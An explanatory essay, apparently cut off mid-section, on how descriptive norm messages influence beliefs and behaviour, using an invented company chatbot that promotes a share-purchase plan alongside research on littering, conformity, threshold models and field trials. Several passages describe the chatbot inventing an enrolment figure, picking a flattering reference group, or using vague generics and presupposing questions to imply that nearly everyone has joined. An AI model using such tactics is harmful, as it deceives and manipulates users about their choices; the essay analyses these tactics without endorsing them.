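# How conversational AI can influence people by describing what others think or do

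## What a descriptive norm message is

A descriptive norm is what the people in a group actually do, think or feel. A descriptive norm message states or hints at such a norm, as in "nine in ten of your neighbours recycle", "most patients your age have had the vaccine" or "nobody here wears a tie". Advertisers and health campaigns used these messages long before chatbots existed. A chatbot can use one in a private conversation and word it for the person reading.

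An invented case shows the forms such a message can take. An employee asks her company's chatbot whether to join the share-purchase plan, through which staff buy company shares out of their wages. It might give any of these five replies:

- "You pay 15 per cent less than the market price, so a £10 share costs you £8.50."
- "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined." The chatbot has access to the enrolment records, and the figure is correct.
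- "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined." The chatbot has no enrolment records and has made the figure up.
- "Most people at your stage have signed up; when would you like to start?"
- "Many people feel nervous at first and are glad later."

The discount is an argument, meaning a reason that bears on the question itself. It would be just as good a reason if nobody else in the building had joined. It may not settle the matter, since the share price can fall before she is able to sell, but she can check the discount against the rules of the plan. The other replies describe only the people who joined and leave out the plan's terms.

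A descriptive norm appeal tells people what proportion of a reference group does something, according to *They approve but they don't act* (2024), a study of appeals for sustainable behaviour. The reference group is the set of people whose behaviour or opinion the message describes. "Your department" is a clear reference group. "People at your stage" could mean people of the same age, people in the same pay grade or everyone hired in the same year, and a chatbot built to raise enrolment could choose whichever group has the highest rate. The choice matters because people care more about what some groups do than others. In the chapter *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), the philosopher Bicchieri gives the example of a young woman in Philadelphia who buys very high heels. She cares about the fashionable crowd in her own town and probably not about what women wear in India, or even in New Orleans. *Differential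 Effects of Friendship and School Norms on Adolescents' Defending* (2025), an experiment on cyberbullying, also starts from the expectation that a group's norms should have more influence when membership is part of how a person sees herself.

The perceived norm is what the employee believes about her colleagues, and it may be wrong before the chatbot says anything. Tankard and Paluck, in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, write that people's perceptions rarely match the actual rates of behaviour around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a set of interviews in which all the landlords were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet estimated that only half of other landlords would be. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. A true figure can correct such a mistake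 and a made-up 68 can create one, but the employee cannot tell from the message which she has been given, because the wording is identical.

The reply about nervousness is a norm message even though it describes what people feel rather than what they do. It also predicts that she too will be glad, and it doesn't mention anyone who had regrets.

Norm messages often appear in lists of nudges. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing incentives much. A sentence about colleagues fits this definition because it leaves the price and the options unchanged, while the discount does not fit because it changes the incentive. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a study of recommendations written by a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), counts descriptive norms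 as a nudge that gives people a social reference point. It also treats nudging and persuasion as overlapping, which seems right for a chatbot because, when the whole choice takes place in conversation, the same sentence can present an option and persuade someone to take it.

### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Telling the employee that her colleagues think she *ought* to join would convey an injunctive norm, which is what people in a group approve or disapprove of. None of the five replies does this. The distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms, in this form, comes from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). Social scientists at the time disagreed about whether norms explained much of human behaviour, and the three psychologists thought this was partly because the word "norm" covered both what is done and what ought to be done. In their account,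 descriptive norms motivate people by providing evidence of what is likely to work, while injunctive norms motivate them through the prospect of social sanctions.

What people do often matches what they approve of, but the two can differ. *Behavioral contagion on social media*, a study of what people disclose about themselves online, gives the example of organ donation, which many people think is noble, though far fewer sign the donor register.

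Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren tested the distinction by studying littering. In a hospital parking garage, they watched 139 people return to their cars and find a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or scattered litter on it, so that its condition showed what other people did there. Overall, 41 per cent of people dropped the handbill on a littered floor, compared with 11 per cent on a clean one. The gap was wider when an accomplice had just drawn their attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them (54 per cent against 6 per cent) than when the accomplice only walked past (32 per cent against 14 per cent).

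In a later experiment in the series, the researchers added a sign of disapproval by sweeping the litter in the garage into piles, without changing the amount. When the accomplice dropped a handbill, 18 per cent of people littered near the swept piles and 45 per cent where the litter lay scattered. Without the dropped handbill, the rates were 29 and 33 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing a stranger drop paper therefore went with less littering where the surroundings signalled disapproval and more where they suggested that littering was common.

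These were field studies that could not measure what people were attending to, and the researchers conceded that some of the results have other explanations. One such result comes from a dormitory mail room, where there was less littering when a single watermelon rind lay on an otherwise clean floor than when the floor was spotless (3.6 per cent against 10.7). The rind supposedly made people notice how clean the rest of the floor was, but it may instead have reminded them that people object to litter. When Bergquist and colleagues repeated the work in 2021, they again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones, but they found more littering with a single piece of litter than with none. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records their results as mixed. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, a follow-up to the original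 studies, drawing attention to disapproval reduced littering in both clean and dirty surroundings, while drawing attention to what people did had a much less general effect. Taken together, the evidence supports the distinction between the two kinds of norm better than it supports the detailed theory of attention built on it.

In the garage, the state of the floor conveyed the norm without anyone making a claim about other people. Likewise, Dear-Ferguson (2025) found that online participants who were shown videos of clean and littered sites perceived a weaker norm of littering at the clean ones. A chatbot can also convey a norm without stating it in a sentence, for example by putting a "popular" label beside one of the options it displays.

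Research on AI persuasion does not always distinguish descriptive norms from injunctive ones. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one AI agent tries to change another's view. Its instructions for using norms let it appeal either to common attitudes and behaviour or to expectations that people would be judged for breaking. With instructions like these, researchers cannot tell from the result which kind of norm was responsible for any change in view.

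### Conveying a norm without a figure

Writing "68 of 100" when it is false is risky, because anyone with the enrolment records can refute it. A writer can give much the same impression in several other ways without that risk.

The simplest descriptive norm messages use vague quantifiers such as "most" and "many". "Most" means more than half of a group, so it could mean 51 per cent or 95 per cent, and no one can check the claim until the group is specified. "Many" has no agreed minimum. If 2,000 of a company's 40,000 employees have joined a plan, it is accurate to say that many employees have joined, although they make up only 5 per cent of the staff.

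A generic statement has no quantifier, as in "People at your stage join the plan." Linguists and psychologists study such statements because people accept them on weak evidence but draw strong conclusions from them. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2010 experiment by Cimpian and colleagues that established this. Some participants read a generic about an imaginary animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated how many lorches had them. The average answer was about 95 per cent. Others learned the percentage first and judged whether the generic was true. The percentages at which they answered "true" averaged only about 70, and some participants accepted the generic at far lower percentages. The gap did not appear when the statements used "most".

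Cella and colleagues then asked whether the same holds for statements about people. In one of their studies, 213 American adults read about invented groups living on a remote island. Some read about animals and others about people, and the gap was about equally large for both. A chatbot could therefore make a generic statement about colleagues that a fair judge would accept as true, and the employee might still conclude that nearly everyone had joined. It is uncertain how far this applies to a real office, because the participants knew nothing about the islanders, whereas the employee knows her colleagues. According to one leading explanation, listeners assume a high proportion only when their background knowledge does not point to a lower one.

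The generic "you" describes what people think or do without naming a group, as in "You worry for a month, and then you're glad you did it." Cella and colleagues left this form out of their test sentences on dangerous and neutral traits because earlier research had found that it conveys norms and broad generalisations by itself.

A sentence presupposes something when it takes it for granted instead of asserting it, and the usual test is whether answering "no" leaves the content unchallenged. If the chatbot asks, "Would you like to join the rest of your team in the plan?", neither a yes nor a no disputes that the rest of the employee's team is in the plan. To dispute that, she has to object to the question instead of answering it. The first half of the reply about people at her stage asserts a norm with a vague quantifier, and the second half, "when would you like to start?", presupposes that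 she will do as they did.

### Hard cases

Suppose the chatbot had written that most independent financial advisers recommend plans with a discount. This is a norm message because it describes what a group thinks. But the advisers know things that the employee does not, so their agreement is also evidence about the plan. A rough test is to imagine the same sentence about an equal number of people with no knowledge of finance. If it would lose most of its force, that force comes from expertise, and the employee has reason to ask what the advisers know. If it would lose little, the message persuades mainly through the number of people who agree.

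Product ratings combine a summary of what buyers think, such as an average of 4.6 stars, with individual reviews. A review reporting that a hinge broke after a month is an argument, and would be one even if its writer were the only customer. Bicchieri attributes the appeal of sites that collect buyers' comments to social proof, the tendency to copy others because we think they know more than we do, in this case because they have bought the product.

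One person's testimonial ("Maria in accounts joined and has never regretted it") does not describe a group, so it is not strictly a norm message, though a chatbot may imply a norm by presenting Maria as typical. A testimonial can still prompt imitation. Bicchieri reports that a village chief's wife breastfed her children from birth, although most people there believed the first milk was harmful. Other women followed her, partly to please a powerful woman and partly because they could see that her children were healthy. *Nudging Sustainable Choices* similarly reserves the term "descriptive norm" for what the broader group does, while recognizing that individuals whom people value can also serve as a reference point.

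A user may also ask what most people do. If the employee asks how many colleagues have joined, "68 of 100" answers her question, and responding with an argument about the discount instead would be evasive. This is the same norm message as before, but the fact that she asked for it is relevant to whether it is an attempt to influence her and, separately, to whether it could be manipulative.

For some questions, the right answer depends entirely on what others do. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, the best reason to keep right was that everybody else would. Similarly, if the share plan had required half the staff to enroll before it could go ahead, the number of members would have been one of its terms.

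Even where nothing needs coordinating, a norm can be evidence. Cialdini and colleagues put the reasoning into a sentence: ["If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do."](Cialdini and colleagues)

Bicchieri adds that copying can be rational when information is hard or expensive to get, when we lack expertise, or when the choice matters little. An employee who doesn't understand share prices and has an hour to decide may do well to follow 68 colleagues, since some of them have presumably read the rules.

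How strong the colleagues' example is as evidence depends on how they came to join. Bicchieri defines a descriptive norm more narrowly than most psychologists, as a pattern that people prefer to follow if they believe most of their reference network follows it. If each colleague joined for the discount and would have done so alone, she would call the pattern a custom, like carrying an umbrella in the rain. A custom gives the person reading the message better evidence that the plan will suit her. In an invented example, a colleague who studies the plan alone joins with probability 0.7 if it suits people like her and 0.5 if it does not, so each independent decision to join multiplies the odds that it suits them by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Ten such decisions multiply the odds by about 29 and turn an even chance into roughly 97 per cent. If nine of the ten merely copied the first, the factor stays at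 1.4 and the even chance rises to 58 per cent.

"All ten of your teammates have joined" is true in both situations. Bicchieri's portfolio managers are a real example of the second. They make similar choices partly because a manager who loses money along with everyone else looks less foolish. A norm message can therefore be accurate and still be poor evidence, and a chatbot that doesn't know how people decided cannot tell the employee which situation applies. The made-up 68 is no evidence at all, because the chatbot would have produced it whatever her colleagues had done.

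## How a statement about other people changes beliefs and behaviour

Suppose the employee guesses that about 40 per cent of her department have joined the share plan, and the chatbot then tells her that 70 per cent have. This can affect her decision only if she believes it enough to revise her guess and the revised guess matters to her. Either condition can fail, so the same statement may influence one employee but not another. If she does join, she slightly raises the figure that her colleagues may hear.

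### From the message to the perceived norm

How far she revises her guess depends on how much she trusts the chatbot's figure compared with her own. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a simple answer if we treat both figures as survey results. Suppose her guess of 40 per cent is as firm as if she had asked ten colleagues and found that four had joined. If she gives the chatbot's 70 per cent as much weight as a survey of 20 colleagues, it adds 14 who have joined and six who have not. The total is then 18 out of 30, so her perceived norm rises to 60 per cent. If she gives it only as much weight as a survey of five, it adds 3.5 out of five. The total is then 7.5 out of 15, so her perceived norm rises to 50 per cent.

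In general, if her earlier guess p₀ is worth n observations and she treats the message m as worth k, then

new perceived norm = (n × p₀ + k × m) / (n + k).

The weight k measures how much she trusts the message, and it need not match the number of people mentioned. "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined" sounds like 100 observations, but she may count it as five if she suspects that the chatbot made it up. If she does not trust it at all, k is zero and she stays at 40 per cent. A strong prior view, represented by a large n, also limits how far the message moves her. Someone in the payroll office whose guess of 40 per cent is worth 100 observations would move only to 45 per cent if she counted the message as 20.

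People depart from this rule in two common ways, according to Benjamin's survey of the research, cited in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024). They may give too little weight to what they believed before (base-rate neglect) or react too little to new information (conservatism). If the employee treated her own ten observations as five, she would end at 64 per cent instead of 60. If she treated the message as ten observations instead of 20, she would end at 55. The order in which people receive information also affects their final beliefs, although it makes no difference in the formula.

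People may also believe what suits them. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, describe an experiment in which participants had to decide which of two statements was true, that most earlier participants had lied or that most had not. They then rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing they could gain by lying. Of those who knew about the die roll in advance, 62.8 per cent decided that most had lied, compared with 47.2 per cent of those who did not. The researchers found no such bias in this experiment when the statements were about what others approved of rather than what they had done.

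### Other people as evidence

Once the employee believes that most of her colleagues have joined, she may want to join too, either because she takes their decisions as a sign that the plan is good or because she wants to avoid being the odd one out. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these reasons the names that researchers still use. Informational influence is accepting what others say or do as evidence about reality, and normative influence is conforming to what others expect. The word "normative" can be misleading here, because a message about a descriptive norm can exert either kind of influence.

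As with the ten teammates earlier, how strongly the others' decisions count as evidence depends on whether they decided independently. It also depends on how good their judgement is. If five colleagues judge the plan independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, five yeses multiply the odds that it is good by (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 88 per cent. If four of them repeated the first colleague's answer, the five yeses multiply the odds by only 1.5, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent.

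Many people do not make this correction. Treating linked opinions as separate ones is called correlation neglect, and *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) lists several experiments that document it. The paper connects it with a failure to think through hypothetical cases. In the office example, it would help the employee to ask whether the other four would still have said yes if the first had said no. If she does not, she may end up 88 per cent confident on evidence that supports only 60 per cent.

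The message can also overlap with what the employee already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI system's and treats their agreement as independent confirmation. If both draw partly on the same source, she counts the shared part twice, and the system adds less than it appears to. This would happen if the employee's guess and the chatbot's answer came from the same company newsletter.

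In theory, a sender who can transmit many signals and choose how they are correlated can lead a person with correlation neglect to essentially any belief. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) reports this mathematical result by Levy and colleagues. The result concerns an idealised sender and receiver, and does not measure how often this happens.

Informational influence fails when the reader does not think the others know any better than she does. If each colleague is right only half the time, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5, which is 1, so no number of them would change her belief. Deutsch and Gerard similarly argued that if a question is obviously hard for everyone, a person has no reason to trust the others' answers more than her own. This contradicts the common view that people rely on a group more whenever a question is unclear, but they offered it as a hypothesis and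 had no data on it.

### Going along with a group

The best-known evidence on conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who was responding to earlier experiments that used messages much like norm messages. Experimenters had asked students for their opinions, later told them what experts or large groups of their peers thought, often using a made-up consensus, and asked again. Many students shifted towards the consensus, but Asch suspected in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that some were giving the answers they thought a good subject should give.

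Asch chose a question with an obvious answer. Seven to nine male students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of them were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. The 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of those rounds, whereas people who judge such lines without pressure are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never agreed with the wrong answer, while a few did so nearly every time.

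Asch then varied the number of opponents. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. The rate barely rose after that, and with 15 opponents it was 31.2 per cent. If subjects had treated each opponent's answer as separate evidence, 15 should have convinced them far more than three. The rate may also have levelled off because three opponents were enough to sway everyone who could be swayed.

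Whether anyone dissented mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person in the room gave the correct answer, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority did brought errors down to 9 per cent, without supporting the right answer. If this carries over to written messages, the exact wording of a norm message matters a good deal. An employee who reads "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined" can work out that 32 have not, so she would have company if she stayed out. She would not learn this from "People at your stage join the plan".

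In interviews afterwards, some subjects said they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right, which is informational influence. Others said they had not wanted to spoil the results. Many of those who yielded had suspected that the others were just following the first speaker. By the arithmetic above, they should then have counted the whole group as a single opinion, yet they still went along with it, so evidence alone doesn't explain their answers.

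In a longer account published in 1956, Asch describes a version in which the group still spoke aloud but the subject wrote his answers down. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the usual level. There were only 14 subjects, and all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so the setting was not fully private. Asch suggested taking the group out of the room and only telling the subject how others had judged, which would be close to what a chatbot does when it reports what colleagues think.

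Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two kinds of influence. Each of their 101 students judged lines in two series, one with the lines in view and one from memory, and faced a wrong majority 24 times in all. Some sat face to face with three accomplices, as in Asch's experiment. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed what three other students had chosen. In another version with partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the five groups that made the fewest errors.

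| Setting | Average errors in the majority's direction |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, competing as a group for a prize | 12.47 |

Deutsch and Gerard attributed the errors students still made behind partitions mainly to informational influence, since people judging alone in Asch's control group averaged well under one error. The number of errors probably overstates this influence, because many students did not realise that the others could not identify them. The prize more than doubled the errors, even though every error reduced the group's chance of winning. Seven of the 15 students competing for it said, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, while none in the anonymous setting without a prize did. The prize may also have made the others seem more careful and therefore more believable. Deutsch and Gerard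 thought this unlikely because the others appeared to be trying to answer correctly in both settings.

Students who first wrote down their own judgement were much harder to influence. In the anonymous setting, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38 when students signed their sheet and knew that the experimenter would collect it. They fell to 3.90 when students wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round. An employee who has already told her partner that she will stay out of the plan may also be harder to influence.

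These results have held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the line task in Bern with five accomplices and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid students one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They cite a review by Bond and Smith of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25 per cent. Franzen and Mader then asked the same students five political questions, after the accomplices had all answered yes in some sessions and no in others. The share of students who said yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the group had said yes. For example, 72 per cent of students favoured more power for trade unions when the group did, compared with 29 per cent when the group opposed it.

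The political questions are closer than line lengths to what people discuss with chatbots. But the students answered aloud, so the experiment does not show whether they changed their minds or only what they were willing to say. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018), 38 per cent of participants changed their opinion on a local issue after a group discussion, compared with 8 per cent after reading information against their view. The study had only 58 participants. People in a discussion also give reasons, so the difference cannot all be attributed to conformity.

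In all these experiments, participants are with other people or believe they are. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that a measuring or computing machine could exert informational influence, but hardly normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". An employee alone with a chatbot has no colleagues watching her, so any normative influence must come from colleagues she imagines, or from the chatbot itself if she cares what it appears to expect. Experiments with simulated peers explore this second possibility. Asch's percentages therefore poorly predict how a norm message will affect someone in a private conversation.

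### How far behaviour moves

A short calculation shows how a change in the perceived norm turns into a change in behaviour when the pressure to conform is mild. Take a household that recycles a share a of its waste. Its own ideal is θ, the share it would recycle if it ignored everyone else, and it believes that its neighbours recycle p. Assume that departing from either is unpleasant and that the unpleasantness grows with the square of the gap:

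cost = (a − θ)² + λ(a − p)²

The number λ is how much the household minds differing from its neighbours, relative to how much it minds falling short of or exceeding its own ideal. The cost is lowest where a small change in a makes no difference to it, which is where 2(a − θ) + 2λ(a − p) = 0. Solving for a gives the household's best choice:

a* = (θ + λp) / (1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of the ideal and the perceived norm. If λ is 0.25, the perceived norm has a weight of 0.25/1.25, or one fifth. If p rises by 0.20, as much as in the employee's revision from 40 to 60 per cent, recycling increases by 0.04, or four percentage points. If the household trusts the message less and p rises by only 0.10, the increase is two points. A message can therefore change people's beliefs about others a lot but their behaviour only a little. The value of 0.25 is illustrative, and λ would have to be measured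 for each behaviour.

The formula also predicts worse behaviour among people who were doing better than the norm. A household might recycle 90 per cent, its ideal, without ever having thought about its neighbours, and then read that they recycle 60 per cent. If it starts to care about differing from them, its best choice drops to (0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60)/1.25, which is 84 per cent. A household with an ideal of 30 per cent would rise to 36 per cent after reading the same message. Bicchieri and Dimant report that Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in household electricity use.

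If a household already had a view of its neighbours, the effect of the message depends on whether the figure is higher or lower than the household expected, so even a household above the norm may not show the drop. Suppose the household with the ideal of 90 per cent had believed that its neighbours recycled only 40 per cent. It would have been recycling 80 per cent, and learning that the true figure was 60 would raise that to 84. The writer of the message usually doesn't know what each reader expects.

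In this model, λ represents normative influence. Informational influence would change θ instead, for example if the household inferred from its neighbours' behaviour that recycling is less trouble than it had thought. With λ at 0.25, raising θ by 0.05 has the same effect as raising p by 0.20. Convincing people that something is worth doing for its own sake can therefore have as much effect as a much larger change in their beliefs about others.

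### When other people's behaviour matters

For many people and many kinds of behaviour, λ is zero. Bicchieri explains why in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), using the idea of a conditional preference. A person has a conditional preference for following a rule if she prefers to follow it only if enough other people follow it. Someone who would still brush her teeth after learning that others didn't brush theirs has an unconditional preference, so telling her that 95 per cent of people brush their teeth will make no difference.

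Bicchieri defines a descriptive norm more narrowly, in terms of preferences of this kind. She calls the belief that enough others follow the rule an empirical expectation, which corresponds to the perceived norm. A social norm, in her sense, also requires a normative expectation, the belief that enough others think one *ought* to follow the rule. Some people comply because they accept this expectation as legitimate, and some only because they fear punishment or hope for approval.

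Asch showed that people can go along with a group against the evidence of their own eyes, but he could not explain why some did so and others did not. Franzen and Mader tested intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness to experience was clearly related to conformity. Bicchieri focuses on the behaviour in question and people's reasons for it. If the employee wants the discount and would take it even if nobody else did, the chatbot's 70 per cent figure is irrelevant. It could matter to a colleague who finds the rules confusing and would join only if most people had.

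Bicchieri and Dimant apply the idea to child marriage. If parents marry their daughters young because other families do, changing their beliefs about other families may be enough to stop them. If they also believe that others expect it of them, that belief has to change too. But some parents may regard early marriage as a moral duty, or believe that it protects girls from rape. Learning that other families are giving it up doesn't address those reasons. Similarly, someone who is convinced that recycling pollutes can believe a message about her neighbours' recycling and still not recycle.

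Bicchieri calls her definition a "rational reconstruction" of norms and does not claim that people consciously go through these steps. People often follow a norm without thinking and discover that their compliance depends on other people's only when others stop complying. This makes it hard to know in advance whose preferences are conditional, and asking people may not reveal this.

A conditional preference depends on particular people. In research on sanitation in India, Bicchieri and colleagues found that family and close friends were a reference group for decisions about sanitation but, to their surprise, neighbours were not. A message about a distant group can fail for two reasons. It is weak evidence about the people the reader cares about, which lowers k in the updating formula, and the reader may not mind differing from that group, which lowers λ.

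When a statement describes a group vaguely, readers can decide that the group is unlike them. In another experiment that Bicchieri and Dimant describe, one player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Some of the second players read that most participants in an earlier survey had returned at least half. When returning half was expensive and the penalty for returning less was weak, players who read this sent back less than those who did not. The researchers' explanation is that players could tell themselves that "most participants" meant people for whom returning half had been cheap.

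### How a false norm can become true

When the employee joins the plan, membership rises by one, which may be enough to persuade a colleague who was waiting to see what others did. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled where such chains of decisions can lead. He gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was people deciding whether to join a riot, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, the adoption of new technologies and leaving a dull lecture.

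In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first window still breaks, but nobody else joins in. Granovetter observed that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

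Suppose someone falsely tells the second crowd that 30 people have already acted. Everyone with a threshold of 30 or less then acts: the person with threshold 0, the two with threshold 2 and the 28 with thresholds from 3 to 30. That makes 31 people, one more than the false report claimed. No further deception is needed, because seeing 31 people riot brings in the person with threshold 31, and so on until all 100 have joined.

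Granovetter writes the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion of people who have acted by time t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the second crowd, this happens when one person has acted and when 100 have, and the false report moves the crowd from the first point to the second. Even a claim that two people had acted, when only one had, would have been enough.

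Bicchieri similarly argues that whether a fashion spreads often depends on how many people are *perceived* to follow it. After Mary Quant introduced the miniskirt in the 1960s, most women would not have worn one unless they thought it was "in", and a vocal minority or a few celebrities can create that impression before it is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such expectations about others sustain a norm only if people also prefer to conform when they hold those expectations.

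A true report can work in the same way. Granovetter considers villagers who would adopt family planning if they knew how many others already had, but those others keep it secret. In this case of pluralistic ignorance, an accurate figure could set off a chain of adoptions.

A false report of how many people have acted does not always come true. In a crowd with one person at threshold 0, ten at 20 and 89 at 90, a false report that 30 had acted would bring in only the ten, for a total of 11. Once they saw how few had acted, those ten would have reason to stop, and if they could, the number would fall back to one. The new level lasts only if enough people have thresholds just above each point the process reaches. Employees might believe a chatbot's false figure for enrolment in a share plan for longer than a crowd would believe a rumour in a square, because they generally can't see who else has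 enrolled.

It also matters who the others are. Granovetter describes a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd where 48 people have acted and 52 have not. If she weighted everyone equally, she would stay out. But if 20 of them are her friends, 15 of whom have acted, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and she joins. A message that mentioned only her friends could lead her to join without containing anything false.

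The model is difficult to use because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, and small differences between them can have large effects. In one of Granovetter's calculations, the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2. Dozier tested the approach in 1977 with records of family planning in 23 Korean villages. It predicted adoption far better than standard methods when background information explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when that information explained less. Granovetter urged caution about the good results because some of the information may have been recorded after the women had made their decisions.

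The model also assumes that once enough others have acted for a person to join, she will still join if even more of them act. This assumption fails for someone with a reason to free-ride. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, list the temptation to free-ride among the obstacles to collective action, along with the burden of contributing and the fear of disapproval. If a village needs volunteers to repair a well, news that most households have already promised to help may persuade the rest that they can stay at home.

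The conformity formula can include free-riding if a household's ideal contribution, θ, falls as the perceived contribution of others, p, rises. Suppose θ falls by 0.05 for each increase of 0.10 in p. With λ still at 0.25, a rise of 0.20 in p adds 0.05 to the numerator through conformity and subtracts 0.10 through free-riding. After dividing by 1.25, the household contributes 0.04 less, whereas conformity alone would make it contribute 0.04 more.

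## What field experiments and social-norms campaigns have found

Researchers have tested messages about what other people think or do on hotel guests, electricity customers, late taxpayers, students and party activists. In most of these trials, they gave the message to a randomly chosen group, gave another group a different message or none, and compared the two. None of the messages came from a chatbot, but the trials show how such messages can influence people outside a laboratory.

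### Towels, electricity and tax

In the best-known trial, reported in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) placed cards in the bathrooms of 190 rooms at a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest. They used some cards to ask guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, and others to tell guests that almost 75 per cent of guests took part in the towel programme. Guests reused a towel in 35 per cent of cases with the environmental card and in 44 per cent with the card about other guests.

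In a second trial, the researchers kept the figure at 75 per cent and changed the group it described. Towel reuse was 44 per cent when the card mentioned guests of the hotel and 49 per cent when it mentioned guests who had stayed in the same room, compared with 37 per cent for the environmental appeal. The higher figure for the same room is odd, because a room's earlier occupants know no more about reusing towels than other guests do, and a guest reading the card will never meet them. The researchers attributed it to people following the norms of the setting they are in.

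Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the trial in two German hotels. Cards with a norm message and cards with an environmental appeal both increased towel reuse compared with no card, but the norm message did no better than the environmental appeal. Referring to guests who had stayed in the same room had no consistent effect. Reuse was already high in these hotels, which left less for a norm message to change. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) then pooled seven towel experiments, most of which were inconclusive on their own. They calculated that the combined results were about 37 times as likely if norm messages increase reuse as they would be if the messages had no effect. This is strong evidence that norm messages work, provided that the seven experiments are a fair sample of all those run.

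The clearest early case of a norm message backfiring involved household electricity use. Schultz and colleagues (2007) left notes on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, showing the household's electricity use and its neighbours' average. Households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day. Those below it increased theirs by 0.89, as the conformity formula predicts for people doing better than the norm. Other households received notes that also had a face drawn on them, smiling if they had used less than average and frowning if they had used more. The smiling face eliminated most of the increase among low users. It conveys approval, so it adds an injunctive norm to the descriptive one.

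The company Opower turned this design into a business, mailing regular home energy reports on behalf of electricity suppliers. Each report compares a household with about 100 neighbours in similar homes. Allcott (2011), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, evaluated 17 randomised trials of about 600,000 households and found that the reports reduced electricity use by 2 per cent on average. He estimated that prices would have to rise by 11 to 20 per cent to have the same effect in the short run. The tenth of households that used the most electricity saved 6.3 per cent, and the tenth that used the least saved 0.3 per cent, so the low users did not increase their use on average.

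These trials are large enough to leave little doubt that the reports work, but the reports also contain energy-saving tips and signs of approval, so the 2 per cent saving is not the effect of the comparison alone. The early results also proved too optimistic. Allcott (2015) examined 111 sites and found that the first ten had larger savings than the rest, partly because suppliers with environmentally minded customers were among the first to sign up.

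For taxes, the wording of the message made a large difference. Hallsworth, List, Metcalfe and Vlaev (2017), in *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector*, worked with the British tax authority on letters to about 100,000 people who owed tax. They added a sentence to the standard letter and counted who paid within 23 days:

- The statement that nine out of ten people pay their tax on time raised the share who paid by 1.3 percentage points.
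- Specifying nine out of ten people *in the UK* raised it by 2.1 points.
- Adding that the reader was in the very small minority who had not yet paid raised it by 5.1 points.

The third version states the same norm as the second and also tells readers how they compare with it. It may work by making people feel conspicuous, or by suggesting that the tax authority has noticed them. These letters are a special case because, unlike hotel cards, they come from a body that can impose penalties.

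### College drinking

American universities have run social-norms campaigns for decades, based on the idea that students overestimate how much their classmates drink. A typical poster gives the true figure, for example that most students at the college have four drinks or fewer at a party. If students drink partly to keep up with what they think others drink, learning the true figure should lead them to drink less.

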